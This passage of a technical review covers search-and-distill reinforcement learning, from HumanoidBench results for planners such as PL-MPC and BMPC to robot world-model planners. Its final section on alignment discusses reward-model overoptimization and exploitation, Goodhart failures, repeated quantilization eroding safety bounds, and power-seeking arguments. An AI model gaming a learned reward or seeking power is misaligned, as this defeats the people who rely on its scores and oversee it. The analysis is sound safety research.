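Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, compared the main programs on 13 HumanoidBench tasks and added their own, PL-MPC. It builds on TD-M(PC)² and makes three changes:

- **Value targets.** They cover three steps of reward instead of one before using a value estimate, with recorded rewards wherever these are available.
- **Plan scores.** The planner subtracts a penalty when its several value networks disagree about the end of a plan.
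- **Copying.** The policy copies actions more strongly if they come from episodes that earned high total rewards, whatever the value function predicted for them.

HumanoidBench sets a reference score for each task. The table shows average scores on eight of the tasks, followed by a count over all 13.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 891 | 651 | 928 | 922 | 911 | 700 |
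| Run | 196 | 358 | 596 | 852 | 658 | 700 |
| Pole | 156 | 676 | 879 | 874 | 879 | 700 |
| Stair | 66 | 445 | 462 | 387 | 461 | 700 |
| Balance-Simple | 120 | 613 | 784 | 599 | 765 | 800 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 331 | 199 | 466 | 700 |
| Balance-Hard | 102 | 104 | 102 | 98 | 387 | 800 |
| Maze | 196 | 348 | 341 | 347 | 353 | 1,200 |
| **Tasks at or above reference, of 13** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | |

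Programs that combine copying with value maximization did much better than TD-MPC2 on most tasks. TD-MPC2 ran for two million steps and the others for three million, so the extra training explains part of the difference. None of the five programs reached the reference score on Stair, Hurdle, Maze or either balancing task.

Small differences in the table mean little because results vary widely between runs and laboratories. For BMPC on Run, Boyalakuntla and colleagues report 358, while Serra-Gomez and colleagues report 828. On Balance-Simple, the two groups report 613 and 87, respectively. The scores also include a reward for every step the robot survives, so a robot can score well by staying upright without doing the task.

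PL-MPC's improvement on Balance-Hard varied widely between training runs. Its average score was 387, with a standard deviation of 255. The robot balanced for the full 1,000 steps in 19% of test episodes overall, but the rate was 51% for the best of the three runs and averaged about 3% for the other two. Without multi-step value targets, no run ever succeeded. On Hurdle, however, removing them raised the success rate from 19% to 47%. Better value targets can therefore make a hard task solvable, but these experiments don't identify a method that works on every task.

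PL-MPC has also controlled a real robot arm after training only in simulation. It placed a wrench over a nut in 74% of 31 trials, compared with 61% for TD-M(PC)². With so few trials and one trained policy for each program, that difference could be due to chance.

### Sampling planners and gradient planners

All of these programs plan with MPPI, which evaluates the learned model up to 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 times per decision. Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, uses 15 evaluations. It takes five three-step sequences from the network policy and blends them with the previous plan. Because the learned functions are differentiable, it can calculate how small changes to each action affect the predicted score, which includes a penalty for disagreement among the value networks. It makes one update to every action in the direction that raises the score, then executes the first action of the best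 sequence. Both planners take roughly 18 milliseconds per decision on a simple task, since a graphics processor can evaluate MPPI's samples in parallel.

Whether Dream-MPC or MPPI does better depends on the network the planner starts from. Spieler and Behnke replaced MPPI with Dream-MPC in trained BMPC agents, without further training, and the average of the middle half of scores across 24 tasks rose by 26.7%. In TD-MPC2 agents, Dream-MPC improved on the network alone but fell well short of MPPI. On DeepMind Control tasks, it averaged 433, compared with 367 for the network and 657 for MPPI.

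A gradient step can refine a good plan, but it rarely turns a poor plan into a different one. MPPI draws 488 of its 512 sequences from its own Gaussian, so it can find actions that a weak network wouldn't produce. BMPC's network has already learned from actions found this way, so refining its outputs is more useful than sampling widely around them.

The improvement on BMPC also qualifies the finding that its network performed almost as well as its planner, MPPI. A different planner could still find better actions using the same model and values.

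Removing parts of Dream-MPC shows how much of its performance comes from the policy network. On Humanoid Run, with a trained BMPC agent, the full planner scored 531 and the policy network alone scored 458. When the planner started from random sequences instead of the network's proposals, it scored 7, even with 512 sequences and five gradient steps each. It still had the trained value function, so good values weren't enough to make such a short search work in a large action space.

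When Spieler and Behnke also used Dream-MPC during training, it roughly matched MPPI on simpler tasks but ended slightly lower on high-dimensional ones. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, since five sequences close to the current policy provide less varied experience than hundreds of random ones. A planner that picks better actions after training can therefore give worse results when it is also used during training.

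### What limits further improvement

Optimization clearly accumulates in this family of programs. A BMPC network can control a dog or a humanoid for 1,000 steps without planning, even though it learned from plans that looked at most six steps ahead. Some results are close to the maximum score of 1,000. PO-MPC scored up to 992 on Dog-Stand, so its optimality gap was at most 0.8%. The best score on Humanoid-Run was 579. A perfect controller might not reach 1,000 on that task, and there is no solver for such tasks, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap better training could close.

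Value error looks like the main obstacle on the high-dimensional tasks where TD-MPC2 does badly. Using values for a better policy improved its performance, but better proposals alone did not. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly identifies the mismatch between search and value learning as the core problem. It adds that methods with learned models still struggle to beat methods without them by a meaningful margin.

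Errors in the learned model keep the plans short. BMPC computes its value targets using only one step of model prediction, because longer predictions added too much error, and Spieler and Behnke found that longer plans sometimes lowered scores. The planner can increase the model's errors by testing unusual actions. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which studies a different kind of planner, found that prediction errors for ordinary models were several times larger on the planner's initial candidates than on the training data. MuZero has a similar weakness on actions that its policy rarely takes.

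Planning over fewer steps relies less on the model but more on the value function. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that moving the point where the value function takes over from the model doesn't remove the error. In *Q-Learning With World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) use the model only to choose actions. They train the policy and value function on real experience, which keeps errors in imagined experience out of the training data. Even a perfect model might not solve the problem, as Boyalakuntla and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer model rollouts brought diminishing gains even with exact dynamics.

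On the hardest tasks, exploration seems to be a different obstacle. Serra-Gomez and colleagues attribute the failures on Maze and Balance-Hard to it. A three-action plan can't show that a distant part of a maze is worth reaching unless the value function already reflects this, and the value function can't learn it until the robot has been there. PL-MPC's occasional successes on Balance-Hard suggest that better value learning can sometimes help, but on Maze the four programs that copy their planners all scored between 341 and 353, compared with a reference score of 1,200.

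## Distilling a planner once or repeatedly

TD-MPC2 and its successors keep training their networks while their planners act, whereas many other robot planners finish learning before they start planning. Developers train the world models for these planners on recorded camera images and actions, without rewards. A user then supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions that would make the scene match it.

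*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the method that three such systems, DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and PLDM, have in common. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_g$. A predictor $F$ estimates where a sequence of $h$ actions leads, and the planner looks for the sequence

$$a^*_{1:h} = \arg\min_{a_{1:h}} \lVert F(a_{1:h}; z_1) - z_g \rVert.$$

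This is another form of MPC, so the robot executes only the first few actions before it takes a new image and plans again. The search often uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which, like MPPI, repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the action sequences that score best.

### Why these planners don't compound

These systems don't learn from their searches. On its thousandth attempt at a task, a robot uses the same model and scoring rule as on its first, and its search starts from the same kind of random guesses. A larger search may improve one decision, but it doesn't make the next task easier. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the world model after each executed action, but it still has no policy that could store what a search found.

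The distance to the goal image plays the role that a value function plays in AlphaZero, but experience doesn't improve it. Planning by this distance works poorly when the robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. On a real robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC's planner never succeeded at picking up a cup or a box and placing it elsewhere. Planning at two time scales, with a coarse plan setting nearby targets for a detailed one, raised success to 70% for the cup and 60% for the box, but the two-level planner doesn't learn from its searches either.

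### Replacing the search with a network

Searching at every decision takes a lot of computation. CEM makes 45,000 predictions per plan with LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns from images. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) replaced that search with a network that outputs the next action directly. The network learned to copy recorded actions, using later images from the same recordings as goals.

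Across four simulated tasks, each tested in two ways, the network matched or beat CEM in seven of eight comparisons and reduced the computation needed for planning by a factor of 100 to 130. On three of the tasks, CEM did not match the network at any tested budget, across a 500-fold range. But CEM executed 25 actions before taking a new image, while the network used a new image for every action, so some of the network's advantage may come from having more recent images.

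Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, kept LeWorldModel in the decision process but replaced CEM with a trained controller:

1. The controller proposes 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
2. The world model predicts the state after each block.
3. The controller compares these predictions with the goal and revises the whole plan.
4. After three revisions, the robot executes the first block and the process starts again.

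This takes 20 predictions per plan. During training, the goal is an image that appears $q$ blocks later in a recording. The team runs the controller's plan through the frozen world model and adjusts the controller to reduce

$$d_q + \frac{\lambda}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the predicted distance from the goal after block $j$, $H$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first term favours arriving on time, and the second favours staying there. A small penalty discourages actions unlike those in the recordings, for which the model is less reliable.

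LePlanner trains its controller to minimize predicted distance directly instead of copying a planner's actions, much as TD-MPC2 trains its policy to maximize estimated value. Errors in the world model therefore still limit the controller, but CEM's mistakes don't.

| Task | LePlanner's success, executing one block / all five | Speed gain over CEM, one block / all five |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 100% / 100% | 49× / 17× |
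| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 94% / 88% | 36× / 7× |
| Reacher (positioning an arm) | 100% / 100% | 18× / 4× |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 82% / 92% | 9× / 3× |

On Push-T, CEM succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block and 90% when it executed the whole plan. Each test had 50 episodes, and Bansal and colleagues treat differences below about eight points as noise, so CEM and LePlanner are about equal at their best settings. Bansal and colleagues report 98% for LePlanner, but that is the best result from eleven random sets of test problems, and the average was 94.5%. On Cube, LePlanner led more clearly, by 12 to 24 points across six sets when both methods executed whole plans.

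CEM's poor result with frequent replanning may come from its scoring rule, which counts only the distance at the end of the plan. An earlier version of LePlanner used a similar rule and also did worse when it replanned often, with 52% success instead of 88%. Each new plan moved the deadline back, so the controller kept approaching the goal without arriving. The team estimated that the distance $D$ changed at each replanning step according to

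$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.579\,D + 0.041,$$

which settles at about 0.097 however often the robot replans. Allowing four times as many actions didn't help. Extra revisions helped only up to five per plan, after which the predicted distance from the goal started to grow.

### Copying a planner once

*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) does copy a planner's actions. It controls a robot hand with 22 joints that turns a cube to a requested orientation. A person first operates the hand for about 15 minutes with no particular goal, and a "play policy" learns to imitate these movements. The play policy then moves the hand by itself to collect data for a world model.

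The planner samples 1,024 action sequences from the play policy, predicts their results and picks the sequence that comes closest to the goal. It executes 25 steps and plans again. For distillation, the team ran this planner inside the world model, starting from 54,000 recorded states with 24 goals each, and trained a new policy to copy the resulting 1.3 million choices.

The table shows how often each controller got within a given angle of the goal in 128 simulated trials.

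| Controller | Within 23° | Within 34° | Within 46° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play policy, without a goal | 15.6% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Planner | 72.7% | 91.4% | 96.1% |
| Distilled policy | 40.6% | 72.7% | 86.7% |

The distilled policy makes each decision in 21.8 milliseconds, about seven times faster than the planner. It keeps 90% of the planner's success rate at the loosest tolerance but only 56% at the strictest. Imperfect copying may cause some of this loss. The world model's errors also affect the training examples, because no robot tries out the planner's choices before the policy copies them.

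In PlayPolicy, one round of distillation mainly saves computation, because the resulting policy is faster but less accurate than the planner. The policy could still help improve results further if it proposed candidates for the next round of searches, since they would already be aimed at the goal. But PlayPolicy's searches always start from the original play policy, and the team didn't run a second round.

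### Repeating best-of-100 search

Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, did repeat the process. In their two-dimensional simulation, a robot with a suction gripper unloads four boxes from a truck. The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a sequence of actions. It first learns from a motion-planning program, and then each round works as follows:

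1. The robot attempts 1,000 new problems. At each decision, the policy proposes 100 action sequences.
2. A simulator runs the first 20 steps of each sequence and rejects those that fail.
3. The search ranks the rest by their reward so far plus a value network's estimate for the state they reach. The robot executes the first 20 steps of the best one.
4. The policy and value networks train on the new episodes and guide the next round.

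The team set aside 5,000 problems, enough for five batches. When training started from the team's preferred policy, success rose at first and then slipped slightly in later rounds, while the robot became faster at unloading. The search used 100 candidates throughout, so the early gains came from better networks. This is direct evidence that optimization accumulated across rounds, although this soon stopped. The team tested the policy only with search, so the results don't show how well it would do alone.

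The results depended on how varied the starting policy's actions were. Robot datasets usually record one action per state, even when several would work, and a network can memorize that one action. For their preferred policy, Chia and colleagues recorded ten of the motion planner's choices per state, using fewer states to keep the total amount of data the same. In one test state, ten samples from this policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten from a conventionally trained policy all approached the same one.

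Best-of-100 can't improve on a policy that proposes the same action 100 times. More rounds don't help such a policy either, even though $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$ equal one selection from $n^k$ draws. When training started from the conventional policy, the robot succeeded more often over the rounds but barely got faster. Adding random noise to that policy's input made its actions more varied but less precise. With this version, success and speed both fell in later rounds, and the robot's movements became jerkier.

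The team attributes the late decline in its preferred version to imperfect distillation and shrinking variety. The starting policy learned from ten actions per state, but later rounds recorded only the action the search selected. The team didn't test whether recording several good actions in every round would sustain the gains.

### When the model stays fixed

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) is another repeated loop, but it uses a learned model instead of an exact simulator. It starts with a diffusion policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. When the model predicts that the robot is drifting away from the demonstrated states, ReGuide adjusts the robot's actions to bring it back. If the predicted drift is very large, ReGuide leaves the actions alone because the model is unreliable there. The policy then trains on the successful attempts, and the process repeats.

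On four simulated robot-arm tasks, these adjustments alone raised success by no more than 5 percentage points. Training on the successful attempts raised it about 10 to 18 points above the original policy, and a second round added another 2 to 8. On the hardest task, hanging up a tool, success rose from 3% to 16% after the first round and 24% after the second. Part of the gain came from discarding failures, but adjusted attempts were also better training data than the same number of ordinary ones.

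The second round helped less on every task. Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues suggest that the model, which learned from the original policy's attempts, became less suitable as the policy changed. They didn't test an updated model.

### What makes distillation a loop

Unlike one-time distillation, a training loop can keep improving if the distilled policy guides later searches, the values are re-estimated as the policy changes, and the model is corrected with new data.

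| System | Distilled policy proposes later searches | Values re-estimated | New data correct the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, PLDM | no | no | no |
| LePlanner | no | no | no |
| PlayPolicy | no | no | no |
| AdaJEPA | no | no | yes |
| ReGuide | yes | no | no |
| Best-of-100 loop | yes | yes | not needed, exact simulator |
| BMPC | yes | yes | yes |

A learned proposer can help even without a loop. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a search over raw actions exploited errors in the world model. Searching over the noise that a policy turns into actions worked better, because every candidate was then an action the policy might produce. *LeFlow* (2026) also uses a learned proposer, but trains it only once, on recorded trajectories. Gains can compound only if the proposer learns from the searches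 it guides.

If a search stops before the result is known, it relies on value estimates, which need updating as the policy improves. As the unloading robot gets better at grasping, it earns more reward on average from the same position, so old estimates become too low. In BMPC's tests, better proposals didn't help TD-MPC2 until the values also reflected the better policy. ReGuide could improve without a value function because it checked whether each complete attempt succeeded.

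New data matter because a better policy reaches states that the old data don't cover. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* describes how errors can then grow. The search moves towards actions whose values are overestimated, which takes it further from the data and makes the estimates worse. The paper recommends keeping the search close to the behaviour that produced the data, but this also slows improvement, as MuZero's prior does.

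## What the accumulated optimization means for alignment

Many arguments about AI risk start from an agent that compares all its possible actions and takes whichever best serves its goal. If the goal leaves out something people value, a capable enough agent may sacrifice it for a slightly higher score. No search-and-distill system compares all its possible actions, and each of its searches is small. But the optimization that accumulates over many searches could still make these arguments apply.

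### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguished direct from amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer computes its response to each situation when it arises, as a tree search does. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping it learned earlier from examples of solutions, so the computation used for learning is spread over every later use. AlphaZero's network acts as an amortized optimizer when it picks a move without searching.

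Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to have different safety properties. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can choose actions unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized optimizer can only generalize from its training data. More computation brings it closer to the pattern in those data, which may not contain the best possible action. If the data contain few harmful solutions, a better fit should make the optimizer safer, and the main danger is that it generalizes wrongly. Developers can then influence its behaviour through the data as well as the reward.

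He described AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, as hybrids. Their core is direct search, but they rely heavily on networks to suggest moves and estimate values. He thought advanced AI would probably be a hybrid too, relying mostly on amortization.

The most important objection is that a developer with a lot of computing power can use it to produce new training data instead of fitting a fixed set more closely. If a direct search finds an unwanted solution and that solution enters the data, the network learns to reproduce it. Filtering out such solutions may be as hard as stopping the search from finding them.

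A search-and-distill loop repeatedly generates its training data by search, so the data keep moving towards whatever the search selects for. AlphaGo Zero's network plays strongly without lookahead because it learned from millions of searches. The term "amortized" describes how a system computes a choice, but not how much optimization went into that choice.

Other critics argued that a network might learn to search internally. Millidge thought this would be hard for networks that run a fixed number of steps without loops. The critics replied that nobody knows what structure such a search would need. People can also build direct optimizers out of amortized parts, as in MuZero.

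### The compounding argument

The case for concern about repeated weak searches has three premises:

1. Each search is weak, so it improves only a little on the policy that guides it.
2. Training stores that improvement in the network.
3. The next search starts from the improved network.

Capping the size of one search therefore does not cap the optimization in the whole system. This matters because a developer might limit search as a safety measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that an AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes is safe only if something limits its capabilities. If the compounding argument is right, a small search budget does not limit them enough.

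The first premise holds for Jones's Hex agents, among others. But a weak search also has to improve the policy on average. A low enough cap on simulations per move can stop ordinary MuZero from learning, but Gumbel MuZero learned with only two, so few caps would be low enough to reliably prevent accumulation.

The second premise holds better for BMPC, whose network keeps nearly all of its planner's performance, than for TD-MPC2, whose network keeps far less. The third premise is false for planners whose searches always start from the same proposals. Even where it is true, gains can stop early if the values or the model become outdated, or if the proposals lose variety, as may have happened with Chia and colleagues' unloading robot.

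The conclusion therefore holds for loops that meet these conditions, but it shows only that the search budget doesn't limit the system. Exploration, training data or the network's ability to generalize may still do so. The argument also assumes that successive searches push in the same direction, which they do if they use the same score, even if that score is wrong.

Compounding also makes early tests less reassuring. In repeated best-of-4 sampling, exceptional answers stay almost absent for several rounds and then quickly take over. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways a flawed measure can fail as a target, and notes that they tend to appear in order as optimization increases, from selection of random errors to adversarial manipulation of the measure. A loop could therefore pass every test in its early rounds and fail later, even if its searches never got larger.

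### Repeated quantilization

A quantilizer is designed to limit optimization. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses one at random from the top fraction $q$.

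This choice makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $\gamma(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$, $\pi_1(a)$ its new probability and $c(a)$ the harm it causes, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi_1(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

If actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause an average of one dollar of damage each, actions chosen by a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ cause an average of at most ten dollars each. The guarantee doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful, and it holds even if the utility estimates are wrong.

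Suppose a network learns to reproduce the quantilizer's choices and becomes the base for the next round. That round can again make any action up to $1/q$ times as likely, so after $k$ rounds the bound is $1/q^k$. With $q = 0.1$ and five rounds, the permitted damage grows from one dollar to 100,000 dollars. If the ranking never changes, those five rounds amount to choosing once from the top 0.001% of the original distribution, so the final policy is not a mild optimizer even though each round is.

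The bound describes the worst case, in which all the harm comes from the highest-scoring actions. If harm is independent of the score, the expected damage stays at one dollar no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

Long tasks weaken the guarantee in the same way. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that quantilizes each of $T$ actions separately can make a sequence of actions $1/q^T$ times as likely, and $k$ rounds of training increase that factor to $1/q^{kT}$. With $q = 0.1$, five rounds and five actions, the factor is $10^{25}$, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

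One way to keep the single-decision bound is to draw candidates from the original trusted distribution in every round and let only the scores improve. The bound holds for any scores, so improving them doesn't weaken it. But the loop then loses much of its power. With $q = 0.1$, the system can never take an action more than ten times as often as the trusted distribution does, so it would take a brilliant action that people take once in a million tries at most once in 100,000.

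*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it improves itself or builds new agents. A training loop can similarly undo quantilization, without any decision by the agent, by replacing the trusted distribution with the latest network. An author at the research organization Forethought describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

These bounds are most relevant to systems that start from human behaviour, such as language models and robots that copy demonstrations. AlphaZero starts from a random network, so it has no trusted behaviour to stay close to.

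### When the score is wrong

Quantilization limits harm without asking whether the score is any good. A loop's benefits, by contrast, depend on how much of the selected score is real. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ as

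$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

When quality and scoring error have equal variances, more selection always improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

A heavy-tailed error, one that is occasionally enormous, changes this. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, named after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, explains why. Extreme values become rare very quickly under a normal distribution, so a high total most likely comes from moderate amounts of both quality and error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one extreme value, which is nearly always an error if the error has a heavier tail than the quality.

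The table applies this to repeated quantilization with $q = 0.1$, assuming that the network learns each round perfectly and the score never changes. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has a larger variance than the normal error.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Harm multiplied by at most | Real quality gained, normal error | Real quality gained, heavy-tailed error |
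|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 10% | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | top 1% | 100 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | top 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | top 0.001% | 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the first round raises quality and each later round undoes part of that gain. After five rounds the average score is about 72, but almost none of it reflects quality. Because the score rises faster each round, someone watching only the score would think the loop was improving faster and faster while quality was falling.

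Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually leaves expected quality no better than without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

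They also proved that a penalty on divergence from the starting policy may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. In the table's example, a policy could produce answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand. That would raise its average score by about 1.5 without improving real quality, and the policy would diverge from the starting policy by only 0.013 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for one round of best-of-4.

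Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. Producing their best example 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

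The more doubtful assumption is that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but only answers of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then come from middling answers with large positive errors, so the gain in quality from selection approaches zero as selection gets stronger. A reviewer objects, in comments published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, that real errors are not like random noise. A measure usually works in the situations that led people to choose it and fails elsewhere. For example, a human judge may rate ordinary research proposals accurately but misjudge one written to manipulate the judge.

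Search-and-distill loops produce errors of this kind. KataGo, for example, systematically misjudges rings of stones, and an adversary can steer a game towards positions where it does. KataGo's value estimates lie within fixed limits, which rules out enormous errors, but rating a lost position as a near-certain win can still lead to a loss, the worst result a game allows.

### What can correct the score

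How much such errors accumulate depends on whether anything outside the loop corrects them. In AlphaZero, the rules determine the result of every game exactly, so the final objective contains no error, and training on a loss lowers a value estimate that was too high. Optimization therefore accumulates towards winning, although self-play leaves some errors uncorrected.

Training robots and language models often requires a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards higher predicted rewards. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and retrain the reward model.

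*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates how much this helps. Let $d$ be the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. If training covers that distance in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the predicted true reward is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward each step gains at first, after losses to noise, and $\beta$ reflects errors that grow as the policy moves away from the data. New reward models reduce the damage from these growing errors, with diminishing returns, but do not change the losses to noise. The formula assumes that both constants stay the same from round to round and that distances are additive, which may not hold in practice.

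*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges, so the team could measure the true reward. After one round, strong optimization pushed the true reward below zero. The true reward stayed positive, even at high divergence, when the team collected new comparisons in every round and restarted training from the original model each time. The best method kept all the old comparisons and added the new ones. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

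The results were much worse when each round started from the previous policy, as in a compounding loop. Divergence built up, and a policy that had exploited an early reward model did not recover even though the reward models kept changing. Restarting from the original model was safer, but it discarded the previous policy's gains and carried only the preference data forward. As with quantilizers, the safest starting point gives up some of the accumulated optimization.

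When a learned goal stays fixed, nothing corrects it at all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much real gain a fixed set of comparisons can support. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, no method can gain more than

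$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Their largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons. If every response were relevant to every prompt, the second limit would be 13.3 nats, slightly more than ten perfect rounds of best-of-4 would use. If only one response in a thousand were relevant, the limit would be 6.4 nats, or about five rounds. Each further round adds about $\log 4$ nats and so requires roughly four times as many comparisons. Twenty rounds would need about a million times as much data as ten, and running ten more rounds is far easier than collecting that many human judgments.

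In experiments with reward models of three sizes, this square-root-of-a-logarithm form fitted the gains from extra data better than the alternatives Aouad and colleagues tried. The formula is an upper bound on real gain, so it shows when further optimization stops helping but not how much damage it might do.

### Near-optimal for a goal, or far from it

Marklund and colleagues call a goal consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, however the agent brings them about. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an AI that edits a power grid's software at random would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone cause serious harm. With the right limit on its capabilities, an agent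 pursuing a consequentialist goal is even useful. A compounding loop may therefore reach a useful stage, then move past it if training continues against the same flawed goal.

This supports the view that the classical theory of utility maximizers applies again to systems built around search-and-distill loops. Their networks learn from searches that select for a score, and the system often searches again when it acts. The classical concern also doesn't require perfect optimization. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier results about power-seeking, a tendency to keep more outcomes within reach, to agents that accept any good enough option. It also covers quantilizers whose base distribution treats all options equally. The proof does not cover quantilizers based on cautious human behaviour, which are the ones people would want to build.

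The opposing view is that these systems are still too far from the theory's ideal agent for the theory to apply to them. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that knows its environment and chooses the best policy for its goal. KataGo falls short of that ideal even with exact rules and a clear objective, and TD-MPC2 can greatly overestimate its future rewards. Outside games, a system meets far more situations that its training never covered.

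A system far from the ideal can still be unsafe, however. If it generalizes badly, it is less likely to carry out a harmful plan flawlessly, but more likely to act confidently on a mistake. It can also pursue a flawed goal effectively if it is near-optimal only in the situations that matter for that goal.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training covers the situations in which a harmful strategy would be used. If a system can rehearse the strategy millions of times in an accurate simulator, small searches can refine it as they refined AlphaZero's play, and the classical theory is a good guide. The success of a strategy that has to work the first time in unfamiliar conditions depends on how well the networks generalize, which the number of training rounds doesn't measure.
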